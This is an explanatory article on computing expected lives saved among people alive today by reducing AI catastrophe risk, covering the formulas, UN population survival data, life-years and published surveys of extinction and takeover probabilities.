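# Expected lives saved among people alive today by reducing AI risk

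## The calculation and its terms

Expected lives saved measures how much an effort to prevent a catastrophe helps people who are already alive. It is the number of people at risk multiplied by how much the effort lowers their chance of dying in the catastrophe. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to value work to prevent an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that is caused by AI systems or their misuse and kills a large share of humanity.

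Most of the published calculations come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, largely by arithmetic, where money or a career does the most good. Its donors were already used to comparing charities by the cost of saving one life. They also worry about existential catastrophe, their term for human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They usually argue for preventing one by citing the vast number of people who could live in the future. Expected lives saved, as defined here, excludes those future people.

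### The formula

Three numbers go into it:

Expected lives saved = living people × fatality share × absolute risk reduction

The fatality share is the expected fraction of living people who die if the catastrophe happens. For extinction it is 1. The absolute risk reduction is the fall in the probability of the catastrophe, written as a plain decimal. A second line turns the result into a price:

Cost per life saved = money spent ÷ expected lives saved

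If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people in the world, a project that lowers its probability from 10% to 9.9999% would save 8,200 lives in expectation. The reduction is 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million, and one millionth of 8.2 billion is 8,200. If the project cost $8.2 million, the cost per life saved would be $1,000. If it cost $82 million, the cost per life would be $10,000. The result doesn't depend on the starting probability, so a drop from 50% to 49.9999% would save the same number of lives.

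If some people would survive the catastrophe, preventing it saves fewer lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The projected population is just under 9 billion, so they multiply the probability of the catastrophe by 5/9 to get each person's risk of dying in it. With that fatality share, the same project saves about 4,600 lives instead of 8,200.

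The 8,200 is an expected value, the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing everyone's death, and otherwise it does not change the death toll. Valuing this gamble the same as saving 8,200 people for certain is a standard choice in this literature, but someone who dislikes very long odds can reject it.

### The break-even price

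The same arithmetic runs backwards. A donor who knows what it costs to save a life elsewhere can ask how much a given fall in risk is worth paying for:

Break-even price = expected lives saved × cost of saving a life elsewhere

Work on risk saves more lives per dollar than the alternative only below that price. The best-known example is from the blogger Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He wrote that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, and that saving 7,000 lives through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell would cost $30 million. These figures imply a population of 7 billion and a cost of a little under $4,300 per life. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023), a post on the same forum, repeats the calculation with 8 billion people and $5,000 per life, and gets $40 million. A little more than half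 of the difference comes from the higher cost per life, and the rest from the larger population.

Alexander raised the example but doubted that it mattered. He did not believe that anyone was really asking for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely. He thought that numbers that small can't be calculated reliably, and that a person with $30 million could probably do much better anyway. The small numbers are less of a problem than they seem, because $30 million for a millionth is the same rate as $3 billion for a ten-thousandth, and a large programme consists of many small pieces of work whose separate effects nobody can measure. His other reason is a claim about what money can buy, and the post gives no estimate to support it. A break-even price doesn't provide that estimate either. It is the most that a given reduction in risk is worth paying for, calculated from the number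 of people alive and the price of saving them some other way, so it would be the same even if no project could lower the risk.

### Units, and two meanings of "one percent"

Because the reductions are small, writers use special units for them. The 2023 post defines a *microdoom* as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. Others use the *basis point*, a finance term for one hundredth of a percentage point, which equals 100 microdooms. In *.01% Fund*, Linch (2022) proposed a fund to find projects that could remove at least one basis point of existential risk, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Linch later called those prices off-the-cuff and, six months after publication, had no real plans to start the fund.

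| Fall in probability | As a decimal | Expected lives saved | Break-even price at $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microdoom | 0.000001 | 8,200 | $41 million |
| 1 basis point | 0.0001 | 820,000 | $4.1 billion |
| 1 percentage point | 0.01 | 82 million | $410 billion |

The lives and prices in the table assume 8.2 billion people and a catastrophe that kills them all. The second assumption matters for any estimate that uses microdooms, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. A world in which AI systems permanently took control from humans but left most of them alive would also count as one. Averting a microdoom of that kind would save far fewer than 8,200 people alive today.

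Confusing absolute and relative reductions in risk is a worse source of error. "The programme cuts the risk by 1%" can mean either. If the risk starts at 10%, an *absolute* reduction of one percentage point lowers it to 9% and saves 82 million lives in expectation. A *relative* reduction of 1% lowers it from 10% to 9.9% and saves 8.2 million. The two results differ by a factor of ten. This factor is always one divided by the starting risk, so it is 2 when the risk is 50% and 100 when the risk is 1%.

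Gregory Lewis, a writer in the effective altruist movement, used a relative reduction in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), one of the early estimates that count only living people. He supposed that spending $1 billion every year of the century would cut the century's extinction risk "proportionately" by 1%, from 1% to 0.99%, which is a cut of one basis point. A reader who took the 1% cut for a percentage point would think the programme eliminated the risk. Under Linch's proposal, a reader who knew the subject well asked whether "0.01%" meant 0.01 percentage points, and the answer was yes. If it had meant a relative cut, the fund's minimum target at a starting risk of 10% would have been 82,000 lives instead of 820,000.

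Where an author gives a relative reduction, the formula needs the starting risk as a fourth factor:

Expected lives saved = living people × fatality share × probability of catastrophe × relative risk reduction

The two versions give the same result, because multiplying the last two factors gives the absolute reduction. With a relative figure, someone who thinks catastrophe is twice as likely will calculate twice as many lives saved by the same programme, whereas an absolute figure already includes somebody's estimate of that likelihood. In both versions, the probability has to refer to a stated period. Lewis spread his 1% evenly over a hundred years, or 0.01% per year, and a project that protects people for one year can reduce only that year's risk.

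A commenter on Linch's proposal pointed out that the absolute risk reduction from a project also depends on the other risks humanity faces. Suppose a project completely removes a 1% risk of extinction. If nothing else threatens humanity, total risk falls from 1% to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. Now add an independent danger with a 99% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%, without the project and 1% with it. Total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of only one basis point, because nearly everyone the project rescues dies of the other cause. The effect is mild at more ordinary levels of risk (with a 20% background danger, the project would reduce total risk by 80 basis points), but it means that reductions in separate risks don't simply add up.

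### Average and marginal effect

Suppose all the money spent so far on AI safety has reduced risk by one percentage point. Dividing that reduction by the total spent gives the average effect of a dollar. A donor deciding where to give needs the marginal effect, which is how much one more dollar would reduce risk, on top of the spending that will happen anyway. If earlier donors took the best opportunities, the marginal effect is smaller than the average.

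When Linch named a price, one reader objected that at $1 billion per basis point, a full percentage point would cost $100 billion, probably more than the entire movement had, and that this did not seem like a good buy. By the formula, it would be a very good buy, because saving 82 million lives for $100 billion works out to about $1,200 each, less than a third of the charity price implied by Alexander's example. The problem is the assumption that the hundredth basis point costs the same as the first. A reply in the same thread said that the first $10 billion might go to really good projects and the next billion to much worse ones.

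*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily an average can be mistaken for a marginal figure. It came out of a workshop where participants tried to model the value of persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously. In the model, one researcher chosen at random makes the decisive breakthrough, and humanity survives only if that researcher is careful. The post puts the risk from AI at 10% and assumes that a hundred good papers on safety, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers. The average reduction in risk per dollar is then 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ $10 million, or three billionths. The post multiplies this by the 7 billion people then alive, explicitly excluding anyone born later, and reports a little over two expected lives saved per dollar. The correct product is 21, so the reported figure seems to have a misplaced decimal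 point.

Dividing the effect of a hundred papers by a hundred gives the average effect per paper. This equals the marginal effect only if the hundredth paper persuades as many people as the first, which the author assumed because hardly anyone had yet written such papers. The author found the answer suspiciously large and looked for a mistake that would shrink it a thousandfold, but found none. Commenters objected that caring about safety is not the same as knowing how to build a safe system. They also argued that commercial and military competition favours the reckless, so the winner is not a random draw, and that a researcher who gives up a dangerous project may only delay the breakthrough until another team makes it. These objections all concern the size of the risk reduction. Nobody disputed the population figure of 7 billion, since population is usually the only input to this kind of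 calculation that people can look up.

### Why count only people now alive

People usually argue that extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. This argument belongs to *longtermism*, the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. The argument depends on the premise that failing to bring happy people into existence is a great loss. Many people reject this premise, and some who accept it would rather not rely on it.

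Shulman and Thornley argue from present people's interests alone for a political reason. A government that took the loss of future generations as seriously as the argument requires would have to impose extreme burdens on its present citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley instead use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use, and conclude that spending should rise a good deal even if future generations do not matter at all. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, likewise starts from what policymakers pay to protect existing lives.

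Lewis was addressing people who hold a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, there is nothing good about adding a happy person to the world, so most of the longtermist case no longer applies. Lewis thought it had become common to infer that people with this view could ignore extinction. But extinction in 2018 would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths, and to his knowledge nobody had worked out what preventing them was worth. He made a rough estimate, with a mean of $9,200 per year of life saved. The LessWrong calculation had counted the same way, without mentioning population ethics. Longtermists can also use the result, as a minimum estimate of the benefit, because counting future people would only increase it.

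The question became prominent in 2022, with Alexander's post. Forecasts at the time gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052, so a reader under fifty might well die of it, along with everyone they knew. Alexander saw no need to start persuading such a reader by asking them to care about the year 30,000. He also argued that counting only people alive today seldom leads to different recommendations from counting future generations too. To make the two differ, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million deaths averted in expectation, so someone who counts only the living is indifferent, while a longtermist would try to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

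The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book on longtermism was about to be published, replied under the post that he doubted the two camps agreed about what to do, and that any agreement was fragile because new evidence or more money could end it. He accepted that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he worried that people who come to the subject with no interest in future generations might notice how much they could personally gain from safe AI, judge the danger small by comparison, and push for AI to arrive sooner.

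## Which living people are counted

The examples so far multiplied the reduction in risk by the whole world population. That is correct only if the catastrophe would happen immediately. If it would happen later, some people alive today will die of other causes first. For example, a project that prevents extinction in 2055 does not save someone who dies of heart disease in 2040. It does save people born in the meantime, so a calculation needs a rule for whether to count them.

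World population figures usually come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which gives estimates and projections for every country. Its figure for July 2026 is 8.30 billion people, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). That is about 1% above the 8.2 billion used so far. The figure for July 2025 is 8.23 billion.

### How many will still be alive

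The UN projections include people not yet born, so counting the survivors of today's population means subtracting them. This is simplest for 2050, when the UN expects 9.66 billion people, according to Visic in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*. Liu (2024) compiles UN age groups in *How many children under 5 worldwide?* and puts 3.25 billion of them under 25. Nobody under 25 in mid-2050 was alive in mid-2025, so the other 6.41 billion are the survivors, who make up 78% of the 2025 population.

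Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lists yearly births and deaths, which can be used to estimate how many people alive in 2025 will have died by other dates. The UN expects about 680 million deaths between mid-2025 and mid-2035. Roughly 40 million of these will be children born after mid-2025, judging by how many children born in a decade are still alive at its end in the UN age counts. The remaining 640 million deaths are 7.8% of the people alive in 2025. The same subtraction for later dates gives the second and third columns of this table.

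| Mid-year | People from 2025 still alive | Share of the 2025 population | Share according to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 7.6 billion | 92% | 92% |
| 2045 | 6.8 billion | 83% | 75% |
| 2055 | 6.0 billion | 73% | 51% |
| 2075 | 4.0 billion | 48–49% | 14% |

The last column comes from a table that someone generated with ChatGPT and posted in a forum argument about AI companies. Its figure for deaths by 2035 among people now alive, about 8% or 0.65 billion, agrees with the UN data, but its later figures are much too high. It lists 4.0 billion of today's people as dead by 2055, while the UN projects only 2.4 billion deaths by then, including deaths of people born after 2025. For 2075, the table lists 7.1 billion dead, while the UN projects 4.5 billion deaths in total. Anyone who used the table to estimate the lives saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2055 would miss about 30% of them.

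Using the full population overstates the number of lives saved by at most 8% if the catastrophe happens within ten years, which is small next to the other uncertainties in these estimates. If it happens in fifty years, the overstatement is a factor of two. Removing one basis point of extinction risk from the year 2035 saves about 760,000 of the people alive in 2025, compared with about 400,000 for the year 2075.

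### People born before the catastrophe

Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still care about a person born in 2040 and killed by a catastrophe in 2060. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* distinguishes two rules for who counts on this view. The first counts only people who exist now, and the second counts everyone who will exist whatever anyone chooses. If someone plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer, it harms nobody who counts under the first rule, because everyone now alive will be dead before it goes off, but the second rule counts everyone it kills. Neither rule counts the descendants the victims would have had.

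The two rules give similar totals if the catastrophe happens soon. If everyone died in 2030, the total would be 7.9 billion deaths under the first rule and 8.6 billion under the second, which also includes 0.65 billion children under five. In 2060 the totals would be 5.5 billion and 10.0 billion. Delaying the extinction by thirty years therefore lowers the first total by almost a third and raises the second by a sixth.

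The second rule counts people who "exist whatever anyone chooses", but a large programme to reduce risk changes people's jobs, where they live and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. After a few decades, many of the individuals alive would not have existed without the programme. Read strictly, the rule excludes them, and its total falls towards that of the first rule. The 10.0 billion figure is based on a looser reading, in which people will be alive in 2060 with or without the programme and it doesn't matter who they are. Lewis left open how to define the people who will necessarily exist.

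The first rule gives different answers depending on when someone applies it. A person who follows it in both 2025 and 2060 will count 4.5 billion people in 2060 whom they excluded in 2025. This complicates long-term plans. For example, a student who expects to train for ten years before working on AI risk knows that the people they will then want to protect include more than a billion who do not count today. The rule also affects the alternatives to reducing AI risk. Charities that prevent deaths among small children save some who were not yet born when the donor gave the money, although the rule excludes few of them if the charity spends donations within a year or two.

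Expected lives saved among people alive today follows the first rule. An advantage of this rule is that the count of survivors hardly depends on future birth rates, which are the hardest part of a long population projection. In Visic's summary of the UN scenarios, the population in 2100 is 7.0 billion with low fertility and 14.4 billion with high fertility. That range greatly affects the count under the second rule, but future fertility cannot change how many people were alive in 2025. The survival table depends only on death rates, which the UN expects to keep falling slowly. It projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054.

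### Risk over a century

Most published risks refer to a long period rather than a single date. A calculation for present people then has to divide the risk among the years and use a different number of survivors for each one:

Expected lives saved = the sum, over future years, of (present people still alive × fatality share × fall in the probability of catastrophe in that year)

Lewis avoided the problem by modelling one year. He spread his 1% risk evenly over the century and valued only the reduction in 2018, from 0.0001 to 0.000099. Almost everyone alive when he wrote would otherwise have lived through that year, so he could use the full population. He noted that the same project would be worth less in 2028 to someone who counts only people who already exist. On the survival figures above, waiting ten years reduces the number of lives saved by about 8%. Lewis also thought the risk would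 probably be higher later in the century, which would further reduce the value of the work to people alive today.

The forecaster Eli Lifland did not make this adjustment when he estimated the cost of saving a life by reducing biological risks. He took a 3% risk of biological existential catastrophe this century, assumed a programme would cut that risk by 1% in relative terms, and multiplied the result by 8 billion people. A commenter objected that this overstates the benefit to present people, because new people gradually replace them over the century and those who remain get older.

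The objection is correct, and the UN projections show how much it matters. If the risk is equal in each of the hundred years after 2025, an average of 48% of the 2025 population is alive to face it. The multiplier should therefore be about 3.9 billion people instead of 8 billion, which roughly doubles the cost per life saved. If most of the risk comes late in the century, the cost more than doubles. If all the risk is spread evenly over the first ten years, the average share alive is 96% and the correction hardly matters. An estimate for AI therefore depends on when the catastrophe might happen as well as how likely it is.

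### Lives and life-years

Some estimates give the cost of a life saved and others the cost of a life-year, which is one year of life for one person. The conversion needs one more number:

Life-years saved = lives saved × average years of life remaining

Cost per life-year = cost per life saved ÷ average years of life remaining

Lewis estimated the average remaining years of life by subtracting the mean age of the world's population, which he took to be 38, from a life expectancy at birth of 70.5 years. This left 32.5 years per person. He called the method very naive. An April 2026 LessWrong estimate of the value of an hour of AI safety work used 42.7 years. That figure seems to come from the same kind of subtraction, since it is exactly the difference between life expectancy in 2026 (73.8 years) and the median age (31.1).

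The method gives too low an answer because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. Someone who has already reached 60 will, on average, live well past 73.8. The age groups in Statistics Times include 341 million people aged 75 or over, and subtracting their ages from 73.8 gives each of them a negative number of years to live. Life expectancy at birth is also calculated as if this year's death rates will never change, but the UN expects them to be lower by the 2080s, when today's ten-year-olds will reach old age.

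The survival figures give a better average. Everyone alive in a given year adds about one year of life, so the average number of years remaining is the sum of the shares of today's people still alive in each future year. That sum is 38 for the fifty years to 2075, more than Lewis's figure for a whole lifetime. It reaches about 46 by 2100, and the years that the youngest of today's people live after 2100 bring it to about 48. The last few years of that sum are approximate, because the UN projections stop at 2100 and do not separate today's people from those born later.

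Lewis's 32.5 is therefore about 15 years too low, partly because he used too high a mean age and too low a life expectancy. The mean age of the world's population in 2026, calculated from the UN age groups, is 34.3, and it was lower in 2018 because the population was younger. Current UN estimates of life expectancy are 71.6 years for 2015 and 71.9 for 2020. But the method gives too low a figure even with better inputs, since subtracting 34.3 from 73.8 gives only 39.5. The LessWrong figure is closer, at about five years too low, partly by luck. It subtracts the median age, which is three years below the mean because old people pull the mean up, and this cancels some of the error.

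| Method | Average years remaining |
|---|---|
| Lewis: 70.5 minus a mean age of 38 | 32.5 |
| Subtraction with 2026 data: 73.8 minus a mean age of 34.3 | 39.5 |
| LessWrong, April 2026: matches 73.8 minus a median age of 31.1 | 42.7 |
| Sum of the shares still alive, from UN projections | about 48 |

Changing the average remaining years of life changes the number of life-years saved, but not the number of lives. At 32.5 years per life, Lewis's mean of $9,200 per life-year corresponds to about $300,000 per life. If each person has 48 years left instead, the cost per life stays the same and the cost per life-year falls to about $6,200. A correction of this size would rarely change anyone's mind about whether the work is worthwhile, but the error is one of the few in these estimates that published data can fix.

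The later a catastrophe happens, the fewer people alive today will still be living and the older they will be, so the life-years at stake fall faster than the lives. The people alive in 2025 have about 390 billion years of life ahead of them. In 2055, 73% of them will still be alive, with about 30 years left on average, so extinction that year would take about 180 billion life-years from them, or 45% of the original total. By 2075, half the people will still be alive, but only a fifth of the life-years will remain. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, extinction would take an average of about 30% of the life-years, compared with 48% of the lives. Lifland's calculation would therefore need a bigger correction if it were in life-years.

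A single average can't show this pattern. The LessWrong estimate assumed that everyone alive today has the same number of years left, which its low case rounded down to 40. It also assumed that extinction comes in 30 years. All 8.3 billion people would then still be alive when it happens, and each would lose ten years, for a total of 83 billion life-years. In the UN projections, fewer of today's people are still alive by then, but many of them are today's children, with half their lives left, so the total loss is more than twice as large.

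## The probability of an AI catastrophe

Population tables give the number of people at stake, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgement because none has ever been observed. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which greatly changes the expected number of lives saved. For example, one forecasting tournament produced extinction risk estimates of 0.38% and 3%. If all 8.2 billion people would face the risk, a programme that removes 1% of the existing risk would save about 310,000 people in expectation at the lower estimate and 2.5 million at the higher one.

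### Estimates from 2020 to 2023

Many of the probabilities in published calculations come from three older sources. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next hundred years. This was his personal judgement after reviewing the arguments.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its 169 participants included experts on the various risks and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, debated them and revised them. In the final forecasts, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. In 80,000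 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one organiser explains that they also asked about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and AI experts gave it 12%. Both groups seem to have expected most catastrophes on this scale to stop short of extinction.

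In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to this question. Calculations often quote the 5% median alongside a mean of about 9%, but the 9% is not from this question. It seems to come from a different one, about how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be.

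Using the mean instead of the median therefore triples the expected number of lives saved. In principle the mean is better, because someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should average their probabilities. But a few answers near 100% raise the mean a lot, and some of them may be careless. The median limits their effect.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

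Forecasters who give different numbers are often forecasting different events, such as extinction, existential catastrophe or AI takeover. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would be extinction without a takeover. Few people or none would die if AI systems seized control of the world and then looked after people well, and some would not call that an existential catastrophe. A probability of extinction can go into the formula with a fatality share of 1, but a probability of existential catastrophe or takeover needs a separate estimate of the fatality share.

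Forecasters can also mean different things by "existential catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people discussed their disagreements about AI. The concerned participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers defined the event as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A reader who worries about AI takeover objected that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expect from AI, because they saw no reason why the economy or the population should shrink so far in a typical takeover.

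Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* estimates the probabilities of human extinction and AI control separately. He collected *reference classes*, groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and measured how often those events ended badly. For human extinction by 2070, his average estimate is between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on how he combined the classes. For AI control over the resources that humans now have, it is about 16% to 26%. He expected the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the two ranges.

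The classes themselves give very different answers. One consists of cases in which a newly capable species spread and others died out, as many large animals did after humans arrived. The average extinction rate there is 6.7%, or 0.5% with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest values. For known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, the average is only 0.005%. Threatening inventions are harder to use as evidence because none has ever caused human extinction, and a rate of zero would imply that none ever could. Freitas-Groff therefore began with a standard assumption about the unknown rate, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, and updated it on the record:

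Estimated extinction rate = 0.5 ÷ (number of inventions survived + 1)

Eighty inventions without an extinction would give about 0.6%, and seven would give about 6%. The estimate depends on which inventions count as threatening and, as he acknowledged, on the starting assumption.

Much of Freitas-Groff's result for resources comes from shares, such as the share of land that humans use or the share of national income that governments spend, so it is not quite a probability of takeover. He told a reader that the range describes how much of civilisation's future would depend on what AI systems do, and that people might still be directing them. Using 16% instead of 4%, his highest average for extinction, would multiply the estimate of lives saved by four, but only by counting outcomes that may kill nobody.

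### Surveys and forecasts since 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About one in ten of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

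Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts framed its extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied to critics of the method and conceded that an earlier write-up had described it too briefly. Wording does affect answers elsewhere in the survey. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. Wording seems to matter less for the extinction question, since pooling its three versions in 2024 gave a mean of 18.2%, almost the same as the main version alone.

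The most useful recent forecasts for counting deaths come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians for two scenarios:

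| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single figure depends on how likely each scenario is. A 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of the other scenario, ignoring anything in between, gives a 4% risk by 2100. The dates also make it possible to account for people who would die of other causes before a catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, half of the risk falls after 2050, so UN survival figures imply that, on average, about 70% of the people alive in 2025 would still be alive when the catastrophe happened.

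People who work on AI risk usually give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in the field, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

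The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half. Such figures show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not what AI researchers in general believe. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and does not claim they are representative. Selection can have a very large effect. For example, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

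Smaller polls show a similar spread. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers answered 60% to 80%, while others called the risk low (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher (Alliancy, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*).

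| Respondents and method | Event | End date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, personal judgement, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | median 3% |
| AI researchers, survey, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | none | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, survey, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | none | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
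| Summit attendees, survey, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts, repeated panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |

### The Samotsvety error

In 2026 a first-year university student published a calculator for the value of a career in AI safety. Its default probability of AI catastrophe was 0.75%, which the student attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. A member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student could not remember where 0.75% had come from, and thought it had probably gone unchecked while they were using the language model Claude to find sources. The error was easy to miss because 0.75% lay between the tournament's figures for superforecasters and experts.

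With a probability of 0.75%, the calculator's estimate of one career's value was equivalent to $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, or $5.1 million for each working year. The corrected probability is 33 times as high, which raises the estimate to about $450 million, or $170 million for each working year, if nothing else changes. Both estimates include about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, but the ratio between them would be the same if only people alive today were counted.

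The student had wanted to show that even sceptical assumptions favour a career in AI safety, so the correction strengthened the conclusion. The Samotsvety member thought that most of the other inputs looked reasonable and that the original could stand as a conservative estimate. But replacing 0.75% with 25% also changes the event being estimated, because Samotsvety's 25% was a forecast of takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Using it to calculate lives saved among people alive today requires a separate estimate of the share of them who would die in such a takeover.

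*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models probably learned from much of the same text, including reports of these surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence about the risk.

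### When the result scales with the risk

The increase is 33-fold only if safety work removes the same share of the risk at 0.75% as at 25%. Many estimates rely on this assumption without discussion. Jones, for example, uses a baseline extinction risk of 1% over the next decade or so and separately assumes that spending could eliminate half of it. Doubling the risk in his model therefore doubles the amount of risk that spending could remove.

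People's reasons for choosing a probability are often also reasons about what work can achieve. Someone who puts the risk at 95% may believe that nobody knows how to control superhuman AI and that nobody will learn in time. Another year of ordinary research would then remove only a tiny share of the risk. To allow for this, suppose that a project cuts the *odds* of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. The odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a small project, this gives:

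Absolute risk reduction ≈ proportional cut in the odds × risk × (1 − risk)

The next table compares the two assumptions for a project that cuts either the risk or the odds of a catastrophe by 1%, if the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people.

| Starting risk | Lives saved if the risk falls by 1% | Lives saved if the odds fall by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
| 25% | 21 million | 15 million |
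| 50% | 41 million | 21 million |
| 90% | 74 million | 7 million |
| 99% | 81 million | 0.8 million |

Under the second assumption, safety work is expected to save the most lives when the outcome is very uncertain, and few when catastrophe is either almost certain or very unlikely. Correcting the Samotsvety figure under this assumption would multiply the result by 25 instead of 33. The table is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how safety work changes the odds, but it shows that a higher probability of catastrophe can make the work less valuable.

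The assumption of a fixed share can also fail at very low risk, for a reason the table does not capture. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect other people to deal with the danger. Some of the panel's experts thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. In the adversarial collaboration, six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. If a forecast already includes this response, part of what an extra project would do is likely to happen anyway, so the project removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. But a risk can also be low because the subject is well understood, and the remaining dangers may then be easy to find and fix.

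### How far to trust the low forecasts

Superforecasters have shown that they can predict events accurately, which few AI researchers have tried to do. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust, a method that Freitas-Groff defends by citing research on forecasting and decision-making. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. Killing everyone is far harder, and researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded in 2025 that even a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. Another reason to discount some of the high forecasts is that many people choose to work on AI risk after deciding that it is large.

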